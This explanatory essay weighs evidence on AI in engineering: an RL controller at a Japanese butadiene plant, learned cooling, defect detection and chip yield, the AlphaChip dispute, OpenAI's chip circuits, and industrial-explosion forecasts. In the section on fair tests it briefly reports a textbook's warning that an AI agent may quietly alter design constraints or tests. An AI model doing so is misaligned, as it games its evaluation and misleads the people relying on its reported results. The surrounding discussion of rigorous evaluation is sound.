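ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's PID loops and more advanced conventional controls could not do this automatically.

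ENEOS and Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and entered by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In early 2022 the controller ran the column by itself for 35 days. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's existing alarms and safety systems stayed on. During the trial, several operators phoned a manager to ask if they could turn the controller off, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of (Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*).

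After nearly a year of testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the controller had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's energy use. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, including maintenance shutdowns.

Few AI systems in other areas of engineering have been in regular production for so long. But all the published figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The saving is also measured against manual control, so it's unclear how much of it required reinforcement learning. A controller that adjusts both valves together, and more often than every 15 minutes, might save steam whatever method it uses. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had failed there, and it advises leaving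 PID in place where it works well.

Researchers have also tested an AI system at a methanol distillation plant where Mitsui Chemicals trains its operators. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes how they sprayed the distillation column with water to imitate the sudden cooling from heavy rain. The system advised human operators and updated its plan as conditions changed.

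### How much energy does learned cooling save?

Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from a neural network had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), other researchers criticised the claim because it had not been peer reviewed and they could not reproduce it. The same article cites later, smaller savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre.

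DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested reinforcement learning to control cooling at two commercial sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as live A/B tests, which compare two ways of running the same system. It treats them as good field experiments but not as evidence of wide, lasting use.

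Many trials in buildings have a flaw that makes the savings look too large. Researchers often control only a few rooms and measure the energy used there. If the software lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, whose heaters then have to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show that when energy prices change slowly, the size of the error relative to the true saving is

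e = α₁₂ / α₁₀,

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and α₁₀ how easily it passes between the controlled room and the outdoors. If heat crosses the inner walls twice as easily as the outer ones, e = 2 and the reported saving is three times the real one. For a room with no outside walls, the whole saving is an illusion.

In a simulated cold spell, software that controlled a quarter of a building appeared to cut that area's heating bill by $1.83, or 18%. The rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the real saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the total bill. Of 80 published field trials in commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of the building, and none of those corrected for this effect. Tests on an entire cooling plant largely avoid the problem, because the plant's energy use covers all the rooms it serves.

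### Finding defects

Cameras can photograph every part on a production line, but a classifier needs many examples of defects to learn to recognise them. Good factories produce few defective parts, and the next defect may be unlike any before it. Many inspection systems therefore learn only from good parts and flag anything that looks unusual, an approach called *anomaly detection*.

In one common version, a neural network trained on ordinary photographs converts each small patch of an image into a list of numbers that describes its texture and shape. The system stores the lists from the good parts in a memory M. For a new part, it compares each patch's list f with the closest one in the memory, and the most unusual patch determines the score:

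s = max over patches ( min over m in M of ‖f − m‖ ).

A scratch produces a patch unlike any in the memory, which results in a high score. A harmless change, such as a new lamp or a different supplier's metal, can also produce a high score. If a worker fits the wrong screw, every patch may still look normal, so the system can miss the fault.

An engineer then has to choose the score above which the system flags a part. A lower threshold catches more defects but raises more false alarms. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective, and the system catches 99% of defective parts but also flags 1% of good ones. In a run of 100,000 parts, it flags 99 of the 100 defective parts and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The share of flagged parts that are really defective is

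99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Benchmark results can hide this problem. A common score, the AUROC, is the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen defective part as more unusual than a randomly chosen good one. It does not depend on how rare defects are, so a system can score close to 100% and still produce mostly false alarms on a production line with few defects.

This system can still be useful, since someone has to re-examine only 1,098 parts instead of 100,000. If a second inspection had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 91% of the parts flagged twice would be defective. But the mistakes often aren't independent, because the same speck of dust may well cause an error in both inspections. Scrapping every flagged part without re-examining it would waste about ten good parts for each defective one, which makes sense only if letting a defective part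 through costs at least ten times as much as throwing away a good one.

### From fewer defects to higher yield

A factory's *yield* is the share of its products that work. Rejecting bad chips doesn't change the yield, so inspection raises it only when engineers use the results to find and fix the cause of the defects, such as a dirty chamber or a poor etching recipe.

For computer chips, a simple formula shows how much that is worth. If defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip with area A has AD defects on average. The chance that it has none is

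Y = e^(−AD).

For a chip of 1 cm², halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 defects per cm² raises the yield from 90.5% to 95.1%, giving about 5% more working chips from the same wafers. Large chips benefit much more. At 8 cm², the same improvement raises the yield from 45% to 67%, giving about 49% more working chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips have none than the formula predicts, and some chips have spare circuits that can replace damaged ones.

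False alarms can cancel part of the gain. If an inspection system wrongly rejected 1% of the good 1 cm² chips, yield would fall by nearly one percentage point, about a fifth of the gain from halving the defect density.

A claim that AI raised a plant's yield also needs a suitable baseline. Yield normally improves as engineers gain experience with a new process, so comparing one year with the next would attribute some of that improvement to the software. A fairer test would alternate batches with and without the software on the same machines. Yokogawa says the Yokkaichi controller eliminated off-specification product, but it does not say how much of it the column had produced under manual control, so the improvement in yield is unknown.

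## How can one tell whether an AI design beats the best human design?

AI and human designs are rarely compared as cleanly as a factory can compare alternating batches made with and without a piece of software. The expert and the software usually work under different conditions, and the people reporting the result have often chosen what the software is compared with. One long-running dispute concerns AlphaChip, Google's program for laying out computer chips. Its developers call its layouts superhuman, but critics have found that human experts usually do better on large public test designs.

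### Four separate claims

A report that AI "beats engineers" can mean any of four things:

- The software is faster, meaning that it reaches a usable design in less time.
- It is cheaper, once the total includes failed runs, computing, and the hours people spend on setting up and checking.
- Its design is better on one number, such as mass or speed.
- Its design is better overall, for the same full requirements.

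Only a design that is better overall counts as superhuman, but people often treat evidence that a design is better on one measure, or was produced faster, as evidence that it is better overall. The jumping robot with software-designed rods, for example, lost most of its advantage in height once it also had to land upright. Engineers may be able to find better designs by using the time they save to try more of them, but that needs a separate test.

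### What a fair test needs

The AI system and the human expert should work to the same full requirements, fixed in advance. An expert may add material to meet a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as room for a spanner, and a program that never received that requirement can look better by ignoring it. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook on AI in chip design, warns that an agent may also quietly change the constraints or the tests. The people running the comparison therefore need a check that the agent cannot alter.

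The baseline should be an expert's best work. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles claiming that machine learning outperformed standard methods of solving the equations of fluid flow and related problems, and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough answer with a much more accurate one, and some timed a slow standard method when a faster one existed. In topology optimisation, correcting the same two faults removed most of OAT's reported speed-up.

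Equal time and equal numbers of simulations also matter, but they are not enough if only one side has expert help. In the stent study, Tosca had the same 15 simulations as the language model but ran on its standard settings. The Harvard textbook points out that hidden engineering work makes an automated result seem to have taken less work than it did. A fair comparison would count the hours people spend writing instructions and repairing broken designs.

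The final measurements should come from built objects, and the people testing them should not know whether the AI or a human designed each one, because even a bench test involves discretion, such as whether to repeat an odd reading. The published results should also include every failed attempt. If a program produces a good bracket once in 20 tries and an article shows only that bracket, a reader who runs the program once has a 95% chance of not getting a good one.

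### Why the winning design looks better than it is

Suppose a program generates 100 brackets that can each hold 10 kilonewtons (kN). A simulator estimates the strength of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 kN, and the program keeps the bracket with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest estimate will average about 11.25 kN. If an expert submits one equally strong bracket, its estimate will average 10 kN, and the program's bracket will appear 12.5% stronger.

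This *selection error* grows slowly with the number of candidates, averaging 1.5σ for ten, 3.2σ for a thousand and 3.9σ for ten thousand.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true strengths vary with a standard deviation τ, the genuine share of the lead is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are both 0.5 kN, the highest-scoring of 100 candidate brackets is really about 0.9 kN stronger than the average candidate, but its score makes the difference look like about 1.8 kN.

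These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Similar designs often share the same error, which reduces the effect, but an optimiser that exploits a flaw in the simulator can make it much larger.

Rerunning the same simulation usually repeats the same error. A fresh measurement of the winning design, ideally on a built part, avoids this. If a team builds five equally good brackets and reports the best reading, that reading still contains a smaller selection error, about 1.2 times the error of the test rig. The team can remove it by testing the winner again and reporting the new reading.

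Selecting the best result can also make human performance look better than it is. In Lam Research's etching contest, the human benchmark came from the best of six engineers, who may have done well partly by luck.

### Google's AlphaChip

A large section of a computer chip can contain millions of *standard cells*, which are small logic circuits, and hundreds of *macros*, which are larger ready-made units such as blocks of memory. The positions of the macros strongly affect the chip's wire length, power use and speed. Engineers have traditionally placed them using both software and judgement.

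In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement-learning method for this task in *Nature*. The program, later named AlphaChip, divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. After the last macro, another program arranges clusters of standard cells around them and calculates a *proxy cost*, a quick estimate of the layout's quality:

cost = W + 0.5D + 0.5C.

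W measures the length of the wires, D how densely the components are packed, and C how congested the wiring is. The weights are those used in the tests described below. The program's reward is the negative of this cost. The design's true quality is known only after commercial software has placed every cell, routed every wire and calculated the power and timing.

According to the *Nature* article, AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". This combines a claim about speed with one about quality, and "comparable" is weaker than "superhuman", the word AlphaChip's developers now use.

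### The critics and Google's reply

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaChip with human experts and older methods, including *simulated annealing*. In the first round of tests, annealing and the human experts did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls during the run, so the program becomes less likely to keep harmful changes.

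In a 2024 article for *Communications of the ACM*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined those results with an unpublished study by Google employees. He accused the *Nature* team of cherry-picking and misreporting results.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, rejected the accusations. They point out that Markov had helped write the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google had declined to publish that study because a review committee found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. *Nature* investigated the original article, put it through a second peer review and upheld it in September 2024. The decision is good evidence against misconduct, but it does not show how AlphaChip compares with stronger baselines, because peer reviewers do not normally rerun experiments.

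Goldie and colleagues' technical objections to the first round of tests were more substantial. AlphaChip is supposed to learn from earlier chips, but Cheng and colleagues had trained it from scratch on each design. At Google, AlphaChip needed six hours with prior training to produce a layout that took about 48 hours from scratch. Cheng and colleagues had also used 26 parallel processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early, and tested AlphaChip on designs for older manufacturing processes.

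### The second round of tests

Cheng and colleagues published new tests in late 2025 that addressed most of these objections. They used a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained on 20 sections of its own chips. They raised the number of parallel processes to 256, trained for twice as long as recommended and added designs for 7-nanometre manufacturing. On Google's public test design, their AlphaChip runs achieved a lower proxy cost than Google had posted, which suggests they were running the program properly.

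The table shows the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in a 45-nanometre process. Timing is the sum of the delays that exceed the limit, so a lower figure is better.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Power | Timing violations | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with prior training | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 3,013 ns | 11 hours |
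| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

The human layout scored worst of the four on proxy cost, the measure AlphaChip was optimising, but it was the best after the full design process. It had the fewest timing violations, 22% less wire than AlphaChip's layout and about 2% lower power.

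The BlackParrot result was typical of large designs, where the experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. Results on a smaller processor were mixed. In the published results, annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip had fewer timing violations in five of the nine (six, according to the article's text). Cheng and colleagues' summary that annealing "remains superior" is therefore too simple if timing matters most.

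More generally, the proxy cost predicted the final measures poorly. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of one processor by proxy cost and by each final measure. Their correlations imply that, of two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost has less wire about 70% of the time but fewer timing violations only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that machine learning often uses an objective loosely related to the real goal. That is a reasonable defence of using a proxy during the search, but the comparison with experts still has to use the final measures.

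These tests also counted against the speed claim. Cheng and colleagues estimate that AlphaChip trained 2.6 times more slowly on their equipment than it would on the set-up Google recommends. On that set-up, the 64-hour BlackParrot run would still take about 25 hours, though AlphaChip might have found a good layout before the end. At the cloud prices they quote, the 64-hour run would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing.

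These tests have limits too. The experts, from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California San Diego, did not compete in a blind trial. All the final measurements come from design software, not from manufactured chips. Google's engineers can also train AlphaChip on earlier versions of the chips they are designing, which may help much more than the public version's training helped with unrelated processors.

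### AlphaChip in production

In a comparison Google ran in May 2020, AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial programs each laid out 20 sections of a Google AI chip. The engineer responsible for each section ranked the layouts by their final measures without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 about 0.05% of the time.

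AlphaChip also ranked first more often than the human experts did, but Goldie and colleagues give no tally for that comparison, the one a superhuman claim depends on. The engineer who ranked the layouts may have recognised the human one.

Google then manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts, using 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium (three generations of its AI chips) and seven in its Axion processor. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would never accept worse layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to support a research article. Their argument is convincing, and AlphaChip is one of the best examples of AI design in regular production. But Google's engineers could use AlphaChip's layouts where they were better and keep human layouts elsewhere, so AlphaChip's use in production does not show that it beats experts on average.

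The two sides are therefore partly judging different designs. AlphaChip may well beat Google's experts on some sections of Google's chips, but outsiders cannot check this because the designs are secret. On public designs, experts and cheaper software often do better than AlphaChip. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no other group that had published a reproduction of the 2021 claims. Researchers are still trying to match experts with reinforcement learning. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' finished layouts, because quality depends on many factors besides wire length, including power delivery and the space around each macro.

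### OpenAI's chip circuits

Language models can work on a different part of chip design, the code that describes what each circuit does. In November 2026, OpenAI published what it calls "expert-level design improvements" to Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. According to 凤凰网, the models' changes to one multiplier cut the area of its standard cells by about 15% and its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates such changes reduced the cell area of the chip's vector units by about 13% and of its matrix units by about 10%, and says tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

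Those percentages apply to particular units, not to the whole chip. If the vector units' cells took up a fifth of the chip, a 13% saving there would be 2.6% of the total. The baseline was also the circuit before the models changed it, and OpenAI's engineers might have gone on to improve that circuit themselves.

OpenAI's work with the chipmaker AMD had a tougher baseline, because AMD had already heavily optimised the circuits in its flagship graphics processor. OpenAI's models rewrote the code for important blocks and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture. The improvements were below 10% for a forthcoming AMD processor.

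This comparison is unusually fair in one respect, because a circuit has an exact function and the models used Synopsys software to check that each rewritten version still performed it. But "up to 14%" is the best result, not the typical one. The models also started from AMD's design, so the result shows that AI can improve on expert work, not that it can produce a better design independently. OpenAI says the project made about a year's normal progress in under five months, but this is an estimate, because OpenAI reports no AMD team that worked on the same blocks for the same time without the models.

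OpenAI also compared its models with one another in 9,881 scored runs on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors that use the RISC-V instruction set. With a budget of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra was the best at rewriting both processors to do more work per second. On PicoRV32, its average score was about twice GPT-6 Astra's.

The repeated runs and equal budgets make this good evidence of progress between models, but it is much weaker evidence of how the models compare with engineers, because no engineers attempted the same tasks. PicoRV32's designer made it small rather than fast, so its speed is easy to improve, and OpenAI says that future tests need limits on chip area. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written specification than when they improved an existing one, but the new designs had to meet fewer requirements and could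 leave out features such as performance counters.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) ran several leading open models on the finished Jalapeño chip at OpenAI's invitation. They report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. The comparison uses built chips and strong competitors, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed to the design. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom, and some of the performance may come from better software, since OpenAI says its latest models are also helping to program the chip.

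The development time depends on when one starts counting. OpenAI (2026) said its models helped take Jalapeño from design to production in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to sending the design for manufacture, which they still consider extremely fast.

### Engineers against software in controlled studies

Few studies have given engineers and software the same design task under controlled conditions. Google's blind ranking is one of the closest, and Lam's contest gave both sides the same simulated machine and prices. Neither randomly assigned engineers to work with or without AI. Random assignment is the best way to find out whether the software makes engineers better. Without it, the more capable engineers may choose the software or avoid it. In MIT's jet-engine competition, for example, the experienced students avoided it.

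Such a study would need many participants, because engineers vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

engineers, where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation between engineers. An effect as large as one standard deviation needs about 16 engineers in each group, and half that effect needs 64. MIT had seven teams. If every participant's design also had to be built, detecting the smaller effect would mean making and testing 128 parts.

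Researchers can reduce that number by having each engineer do two similar tasks, one with the software and one without, in random order, so that each engineer serves as their own baseline. Chip layout would be practical for this because public test designs already exist and the same commercial tools can score every layout within days. The researchers could then manufacture only the best few layouts.

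## Would better design software make robots and factories improve much faster?

Even if a fair test showed that software designs better robots than engineers do, the speed of improvement would also depend on how long it takes to build and test each new design and refit the factory that makes it. That time matters in forecasts of an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories multiply faster and faster.

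### The industrial explosion argument

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in their 2025 note for Forethought. It has three premises:

- AI will be able to direct robots and other machines in all the physical work that people now do.
- Those machines will build more machines, so growth will no longer have to wait for human workers.
- Abundant AI research effort, together with experience from rising production, will keep making robots and factories cheaper and more productive.

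Better design software has not yet made robots and factories improve much faster. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) says that the physical side of AI mostly remains in test facilities and demo videos.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once AI has automated physical labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, though in an appendix they also give a figure of a few years. In one calculation, they use the fact that American factories produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate, factories could reproduce their own value in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this. The estimate assumes that owners reinvest everything the machines produce. Forethought said in a reply to a reader that the economy now reinvests only about 20% of its output, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

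Design ability matters most for the claim that robots and factories will keep improving. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, faster than the 15–20% the bank had forecast. Costs can also fall because of larger orders or cheaper batteries, so these figures are only a rough guide to progress in design.

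They also expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, each lasting a year. The next three would then take six months each, so there would be 64 times as many robots after 4.5 years, instead of six years without any improvement. It would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and 5.5 years if it doubled after every five. The improvements could therefore make a small difference or a very large one, depending on how many doublings it takes, which nobody has measured well for robots.

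### Does rapid growth need better designs?

Rapid growth may not need any new technology once machines can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American government data on what each industry buys from the others and found that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with 2017 production methods.

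Better robots make little difference in this calculation. Binder's more detailed series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a doubling time of about 10.5 months for factories that run day and night, before allowing for construction delays. If robots and computing were free, the doubling time would fall to just under 10 months, and if they cost ten times as much, it would rise to 18. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output in the fast-growing economy, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Davidson and Hadshar's rule that robots twice as easy to build will multiply twice as fast therefore holds only if factories, machine tools and buildings improve as well. They acknowledge that other kinds of capital could hold growth back.

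Construction delays also limit the benefit of better machines. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a simple model. If each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, and new capital takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r e^(−gτ).

With r = 0.8 and a six-month delay, the economy doubles every 14 months. If the machines were ten times as productive, it would double every 3.5 months, which is only four times as fast. Designers could help more by also shortening the delay, for instance by designing factories that builders can assemble from standard sections. But some steps, such as concrete hardening, take a minimum amount of time.

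A radical redesign could still matter a great deal. Binder has worked out a minimal solar power system, for an economy with plenty of robot labour, that could double in weeks. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes this as the only public example that came to mind of someone estimating how quickly advanced AI could develop a particular technology. Nobody has built the system, and most forecasts don't examine specific designs.

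### From a design to an object, and back to data

Keil expects superhuman hardware engineers soon, "perhaps *very* soon", but thinks they will still have a lot of work to do after producing a good design, because information gets lost between the digital and physical worlds. It is hard to "write" a design into matter and to "read" measurements of the result back into a computer.

He describes four levels of difficulty in building hardware. The easiest is finding compatible parts in shops and having them delivered, but even then, SpaceX had to delay an engine test for its Falcon 1 rocket in 2006 because the nearest shop with the right capacitor was about 6,000 miles from the launch site. Custom parts are harder because a machinist has to choose the block of metal, a way to hold it, the cutting tools and the order of the cuts. Two machinists can make slightly different parts from the same file.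 Assemblies are harder still because small errors add up, as OpenAI found with its device. The hardest products also depend on complex parts from other companies.

Getting useful results from a test can be just as difficult. Suppose a robot's gearbox fails after 2,000 hours of testing. The robot's records may show that the motor was drawing more current, but not which bearing wore out or why, so someone has to take the gearbox apart. The test also takes 83 days, even if it runs without a break. Engineers can shorten it by increasing the load, but then the gearbox may fail in a different way.

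Software could also learn much of the skill Keil describes. In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, writes that programming machine tools is usually straightforward to automate, provided the design suits what the tools can make. The two views are partly compatible, since Drexler's condition rules out many of the parts that give machinists trouble. If software accounted for a factory's limits, less information would be lost between the design and the finished object. But it would still need measurements to detect wear or a bad batch of metal.

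### Specialised machines instead of crowds of robots

Drexler expects automation to go very far, but not through humanoid robots building more humanoid robots. Factories already do most repetitive work with simple machines that each make one motion. In his example, a product needs 1,000 motions, and each single-motion machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. A chain of 1,000 such machines costs as much as ten robots and does the work of 10,000 robots.

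The obstacle is designing all those machines, and Drexler thinks AI will overcome it. Design software is therefore more important in his account than in one where general-purpose robots replace workers. He offers an early example from China, where a company making a chess-playing robot told the BBC that AI had helped with the engineering and cut the cost from about $40,000 to $1,000. This is the company's own claim about a toy, so it is weak evidence about industrial machinery.

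Specialised machines are also harder to adapt when the product keeps changing. A new robot design might make half the chain useless, while general-purpose robots could learn the new task. Designing production machinery quickly and cheaply would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to build and install the replacements. Davidson and Hadshar's view is closer to Drexler's than the phrase "robots build robots" suggests. They expect humanoids to be common at first, because most equipment suits human workers, and then to give way to more efficient machines.

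### How much time would instant design save?

Suppose engineers need three months to design a new version of a robot and seven months to build and test it. If software produced the same design instantly, the cycle would take seven months instead of ten. Progress would be 10/7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast, which is the most that faster design alone could achieve.

If all progress in robot technology came from such cycles, the estimated doubling time of one to four years would fall to between 0.7 and 2.8 years. That change is smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimate.

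The answer is very different if better designs also need fewer rounds of testing. Suppose a new robot normally goes through four of these ten-month cycles before it is good enough to sell.

| Design time per round | Four rounds | Two rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| None | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |

Halving the number of rounds saves more time than making design instant. Doing both makes the project almost three times as fast, and an instant design that works the first time makes it 5.7 times as fast. But if instant, careless designs needed six rounds instead of four, the project would take 42 months, longer than with human designers.

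AI could shorten the remaining seven months too, by ordering parts sooner or writing the instructions for machine tools. 3D printing helped LEAP 71 build its rocket engines quickly, but a robot has many more moving parts, so printing would probably save its builders less time.

### Could AI learn more from each test?

Davidson and Hadshar base their forecast on *experience curves*, which show how costs fall as production grows. If costs halve every time production doubles k times, the cost after production has grown by a factor of N is proportional to

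N^(−1/k).

Forethought's figures for k include 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and 3 for the economy as a whole. These figures reflect learning by human engineers. A commenter on the essay argued that a much more capable AI would learn faster, so k should be lower. Forethought replied that an AI might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-off gain, after which costs would fall along the usual curve.

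Lowering k can cut costs far more than learning more from each robot. Suppose k is 3 and production grows a thousandfold. On the usual curve, costs fall to a tenth of their starting level. If the AI learns ten times as much from each robot, they fall to about a twentieth. If k drops to 1 instead, they fall to a thousandth.

The commenter's best example was a rope bridge. Modern engineers can calculate the forces and build a bridge that works at the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The essayist agreed that the gains from needing fewer rounds of testing could be enormous. However, engineers can do this for a bridge because they already understand the forces on it well. They are much less able to calculate how a gearbox will wear, and a more intelligent designer might still need tests to find out. Protein designers raised their success rates quickly,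 but they had a huge archive of examples and could run thousands of cheap tests at once.

Having more AI researchers is a different advantage from having better ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68 times as fast, however many there already are. Under that assumption, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 178 times as fast. The paper uses the same assumption to estimate that AI could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade.

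Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that the pattern can continue without limit. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test changes over several rounds, and each round depends on the last. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell concludes that the speed of explosive growth also depends on how quickly tools like simulators improve, but not that such limits will prevent it.

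### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful figure would be the number of prototypes a company builds before a product is ready for sale. If companies with the best design software went from four prototypes to one on comparable products, without more failures later, that would be evidence for a large speed-up. If they finished each design in days but still built four prototypes, Keil's view would look right. OpenAI's device, which needed several rounds of revision, fits his view, but it is only one product.

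Records of how long each step takes would also help answer this question. In MIT's jet-engine competition, manufacturing was the slowest step. If it remains the slowest as software improves, even much better designs will speed up improvement only modestly unless they are also quicker to make.

Analysts could test the commenter's argument with experience curves. If costs fell suddenly when a factory adopted AI and then declined at the old rate, that would suggest a one-off gain. If each doubling of production kept cutting costs by more than it did before AI, the case for an accelerating explosion would be much stronger. They would have to separate the effect of AI from those of cheaper materials and larger factories.

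Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. His example is training a small language model, which needs no physical tests. In a hardware version, the agents could try to improve a gearbox using a fixed number of test rigs. If a thousand agents did little better than ten, the rigs would be the bottleneck.

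If Drexler is right, specialised production lines will become much cheaper to design, and companies will automate short production runs that they now leave to people. For the industrial explosion as a whole, the key measure is how many hours of human work go into each new robot, including work on its parts and on the machines that make them. Robots can't multiply without human workers until that number is close to zero.
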